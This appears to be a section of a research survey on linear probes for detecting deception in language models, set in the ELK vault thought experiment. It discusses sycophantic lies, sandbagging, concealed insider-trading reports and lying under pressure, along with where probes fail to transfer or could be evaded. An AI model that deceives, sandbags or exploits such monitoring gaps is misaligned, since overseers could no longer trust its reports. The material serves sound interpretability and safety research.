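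Because the labels in the expectation-inverted data are reversed, a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0 on it. The joint probe must therefore track something closer to honesty by the standards of the conversation. Consistent with this, a probe trained only on the expectation-inverted data scored about 0.28 on the five truth types. The vault's owner would want literal truth whatever role the prompt described, so a probe like the joint one would not be a direct translator even if it made no errors.

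### How close sycophancy comes to human simulation

Sycophantic lying is the closest of these cases to human simulation, because the model outputs what a person believes instead of the answer it would otherwise give. The model's final answer agrees with the expert in both the lie and its paired honest answer, so a probe that tracked the expert's belief would score both the same and have an AUROC of 0.5. A probe that tracked the model's original answer would have an AUROC close to 1.

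The score of about 0.55 is therefore roughly what we would expect if the probes for plain facts either followed the user's belief or responded to nothing relevant. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations.

Other datasets control for agreement in different ways. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), 29 percent of the honest examples show the assistant agreeing with a user who is right. A probe that detected only agreement could not separate those from lies, but it would rank the other 71 percent correctly, for an AUROC of about 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) is stricter and gives both members of each pair the same reply, such as "Yes, that's right", so the same probe would have an AUROC of 0.5. That dataset also includes only facts that a model judges correctly, since a model that agrees with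 a false claim may not know that it is false.

Sycophantic lies resemble human simulation, except that the prompt states the expert's opinion and the model can copy it. A human simulator has to infer an opinion from the footage. A probe could detect sycophantic lies by looking for a conflict between the model's own answer and an opinion in the prompt, but that probe would be useless in a vault where nobody has stated an opinion. The procedure for collecting lies would also miss a model that always simulated people, because its answer would be the same with or without the expert's opinion in the prompt.

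Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to make sycophantic lies harder to detect with probes trained on other types of truth. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. In two Qwen models, the drop appeared only when Ying and colleagues regularized the probes more strongly. They suggest the change after post-training may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether it causes the behavior.

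Sycophancy may also have several forms. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three hypothesized forms that produced very similar text. A text-only classifier was 57.8 percent accurate at telling them apart, but a linear classifier using the model's internal states could separate them perfectly from layer 14 onward. A probe trained on one form might therefore miss another.

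### A shared direction or a sum of separate ones

Ying and colleagues also questioned the use of ordinary cosine similarity to compare probes. It gives every dimension equal weight, but the activations in their data varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions. They used Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead:

cos_Σ(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* · *b*ᵀΣ*b*).

Here *a* and *b* are the directions of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) then have an ordinary similarity of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. Their Mahalanobis similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because they differ only along the second axis, where the activations vary little.

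In a linear fit, Mahalanobis similarity explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, measured by AUROC (R² = 0.98). Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56 percent. In the seven-task study, cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with transfer, which corresponds to 35 percent of the variation.

The figure of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks, because Mahalanobis similarity is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test examples. If a domain's own probe is nearly perfect, any other probe whose scores closely match its scores will do well there too. Calculating the similarity also requires the domain's own probe, and therefore labels from that domain, so designers could not use it to predict how a probe would do on thefts that nobody can label.

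To separate general directions from specific ones, Ying and colleagues developed a procedure called Stratified INLP:

1. Train a probe on all the domains together, then remove its direction *v* from every activation *h* by replacing *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, where *v* has length 1.
2. Train another probe on what remains, and repeat to collect several perpendicular general directions.
3. Remove directions shared by smaller groups of domains in the same way.
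4. Train separate probes for each domain on whatever is left.

The first general direction was 85 percent accurate on logical claims and 100 percent accurate on lies about insider trading. After the general and shared directions were removed, most of the directions found in the last step worked in their own domain but were near chance elsewhere. A second erasure method, LEACE, revealed directions that worked in some domains but failed in others.

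These results show that directions with different degrees of generality coexist, but a direction that works in every domain may not represent a single concept. In the seven-task study, a probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as a simple sum of the seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than the specialized ones. Perpendicular directions can be added with little interference, so their sum can work in every domain that contributed to it and fail in a new one. Ying and colleagues accept that their general directions may be such combinations. They trained their joint probe on every domain they tested it in, so its success does not rule this out.

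The activations in the seven-task study also formed separate clusters for most tasks, so they often indicated which environment an example came from. In those cases, IRM would not rule out a reporter that used a separate rule for each environment, as with the red and blue vault walls.

### Detecting a falsehood and changing an answer

Ying and colleagues next tested whether these directions affect a model's output. They added each direction to the activations of Llama 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the change in the ratio of a correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5 percent on average (0.05 in log terms), while the general direction lowered it by about 7 percent (0.07 in log terms).

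This suggests that the specific directions matter more to the model's behavior than the general one. But the test favored the specific directions because the questions were factual, while the general direction also reflected sycophancy. The effects were small, and were mostly changes in how confident the model was in answers it already preferred.

A direction that detects falsehood well can also be poor at steering a model. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a range of directions in three models, from one designed to separate true answers from false ones to the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. When both disturbed unrelated text equally, the best truth probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference in averages did. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) found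 a direction that detected lies, but adding it never made a small model tell a coherent lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it never restored the truth.

A reporter only has to read the predictor's state, so weak steering does not disqualify a probe.

### The same feature in different models

If independently trained models represent truth in similar ways, a probe made for one should work on another after conversion. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on neutral text and used them to transfer probes for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. For example, if the target model's own probe scored 0.97, keeping 85 percent would mean a score of 0.90, since chance is 0.5.

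Nyoma compared models by describing each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. Probes trained on one model family's lies had an average AUROC of 0.933 on other families, and 0.821 when the method of eliciting the lies also changed. The test used only 24 facts, small models and lies that the prompts requested. The results were also sensitive to prompt length. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match the lying ones, transfer between the Qwen and SmolLM2 models held up, but one transfer to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0.

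Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, report evidence that seems to point the other way. They scored each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, by how well its output revealed whether an answer was faithful to the supplied context. The scores of Vicuna-7B and its descendants correlated at about 0.51 to 0.64, even across different datasets. The correlation between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B was only 0.04 to 0.08.

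These findings are compatible because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Two models could compute the same feature in different heads, and a linear map between their activations could still match the feature in one model to the same feature in the other.

A feature that several models share may not be truth. Sadeghi and Becker used TruthfulQA, whose correct and false answers differ in wording, and different models might respond similarly to that wording. Models trained on similar text might also share a representation of what people commonly believe. Christiano and colleagues regarded a reporter's ability to work with many predictors as a sign that it is a human simulator, although these probes need a new conversion for each model.

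### Choosing components from one dataset

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, asked how much of a general signal a single training set contains. They trained probes on deception by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in role-playing scenarios. The tests included sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly, and reports that concealed insider trading.

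They divided the role-playing activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and kept the first 100. They then searched through these by adding one component at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the AUROC on the new dataset. The probe's weights always came from the role-playing data. On average, the search stopped after 8 to 15 components, depending on the dataset.

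| What the role-playing probe could use | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The last row is good evidence that a general direction may exist even though data from one environment does not identify it. The role-playing data was enough to set the probe's weights, but not to determine which components to ignore. The components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations.

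For the middle row, a language model compared the role-playing examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the difference, and rated how likely that difference was to generalize. Keeping the 19 highest-rated components closed 78 percent of the gap between the first and last rows for insider trading and 25 percent for sandbagging, without using any data from the new datasets. On a third dataset, ordinary transfer already scored 0.874, leaving little room for improvement.

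Yoo and Skapars tested only one model and one training set. Their method may work because a description can reveal that a component is about role-playing. The method would help less in the vault if people judged every training scene correctly. A component for the diamond's safety and a component for what viewers believe could then have the same extreme examples, and therefore the same descriptions.

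### One detector or several

Designers could also train a separate probe for each kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pairs of prompts instructing Gemma 2 9B to be honest or deceptive in a particular way. The probe trained on the standard pair had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten test datasets. The best single alternative probe averaged 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

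The 0.797 is biased upward because the researchers chose those probes by their test results. When they generated new examples of 16 known kinds of deception, the probe designed for each kind beat the standard one for 12 kinds but ranked among the top three probes for only 8. Some probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, gave closely correlated scores, so they may share a direction.

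The standard probe did worst on a dataset where models lie under pressure about facts they know. It scored 0.374, below chance, while a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. In one example, the prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson protecting the company's reputation, and the standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may have reacted to the model telling the truth when its role called for a lie.

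Across the 2,000 probes in their experiments, the choice of prompts explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual dataset explained only 2.5 percent. This suggests that training environments for the vault should vary the kinds of deception before adding more buildings or valuables. Natarajan and colleagues recommend deciding which kinds of deception matter most and building probes for those, but nobody could write the prompts needed to build a probe for a theft that no human understands.
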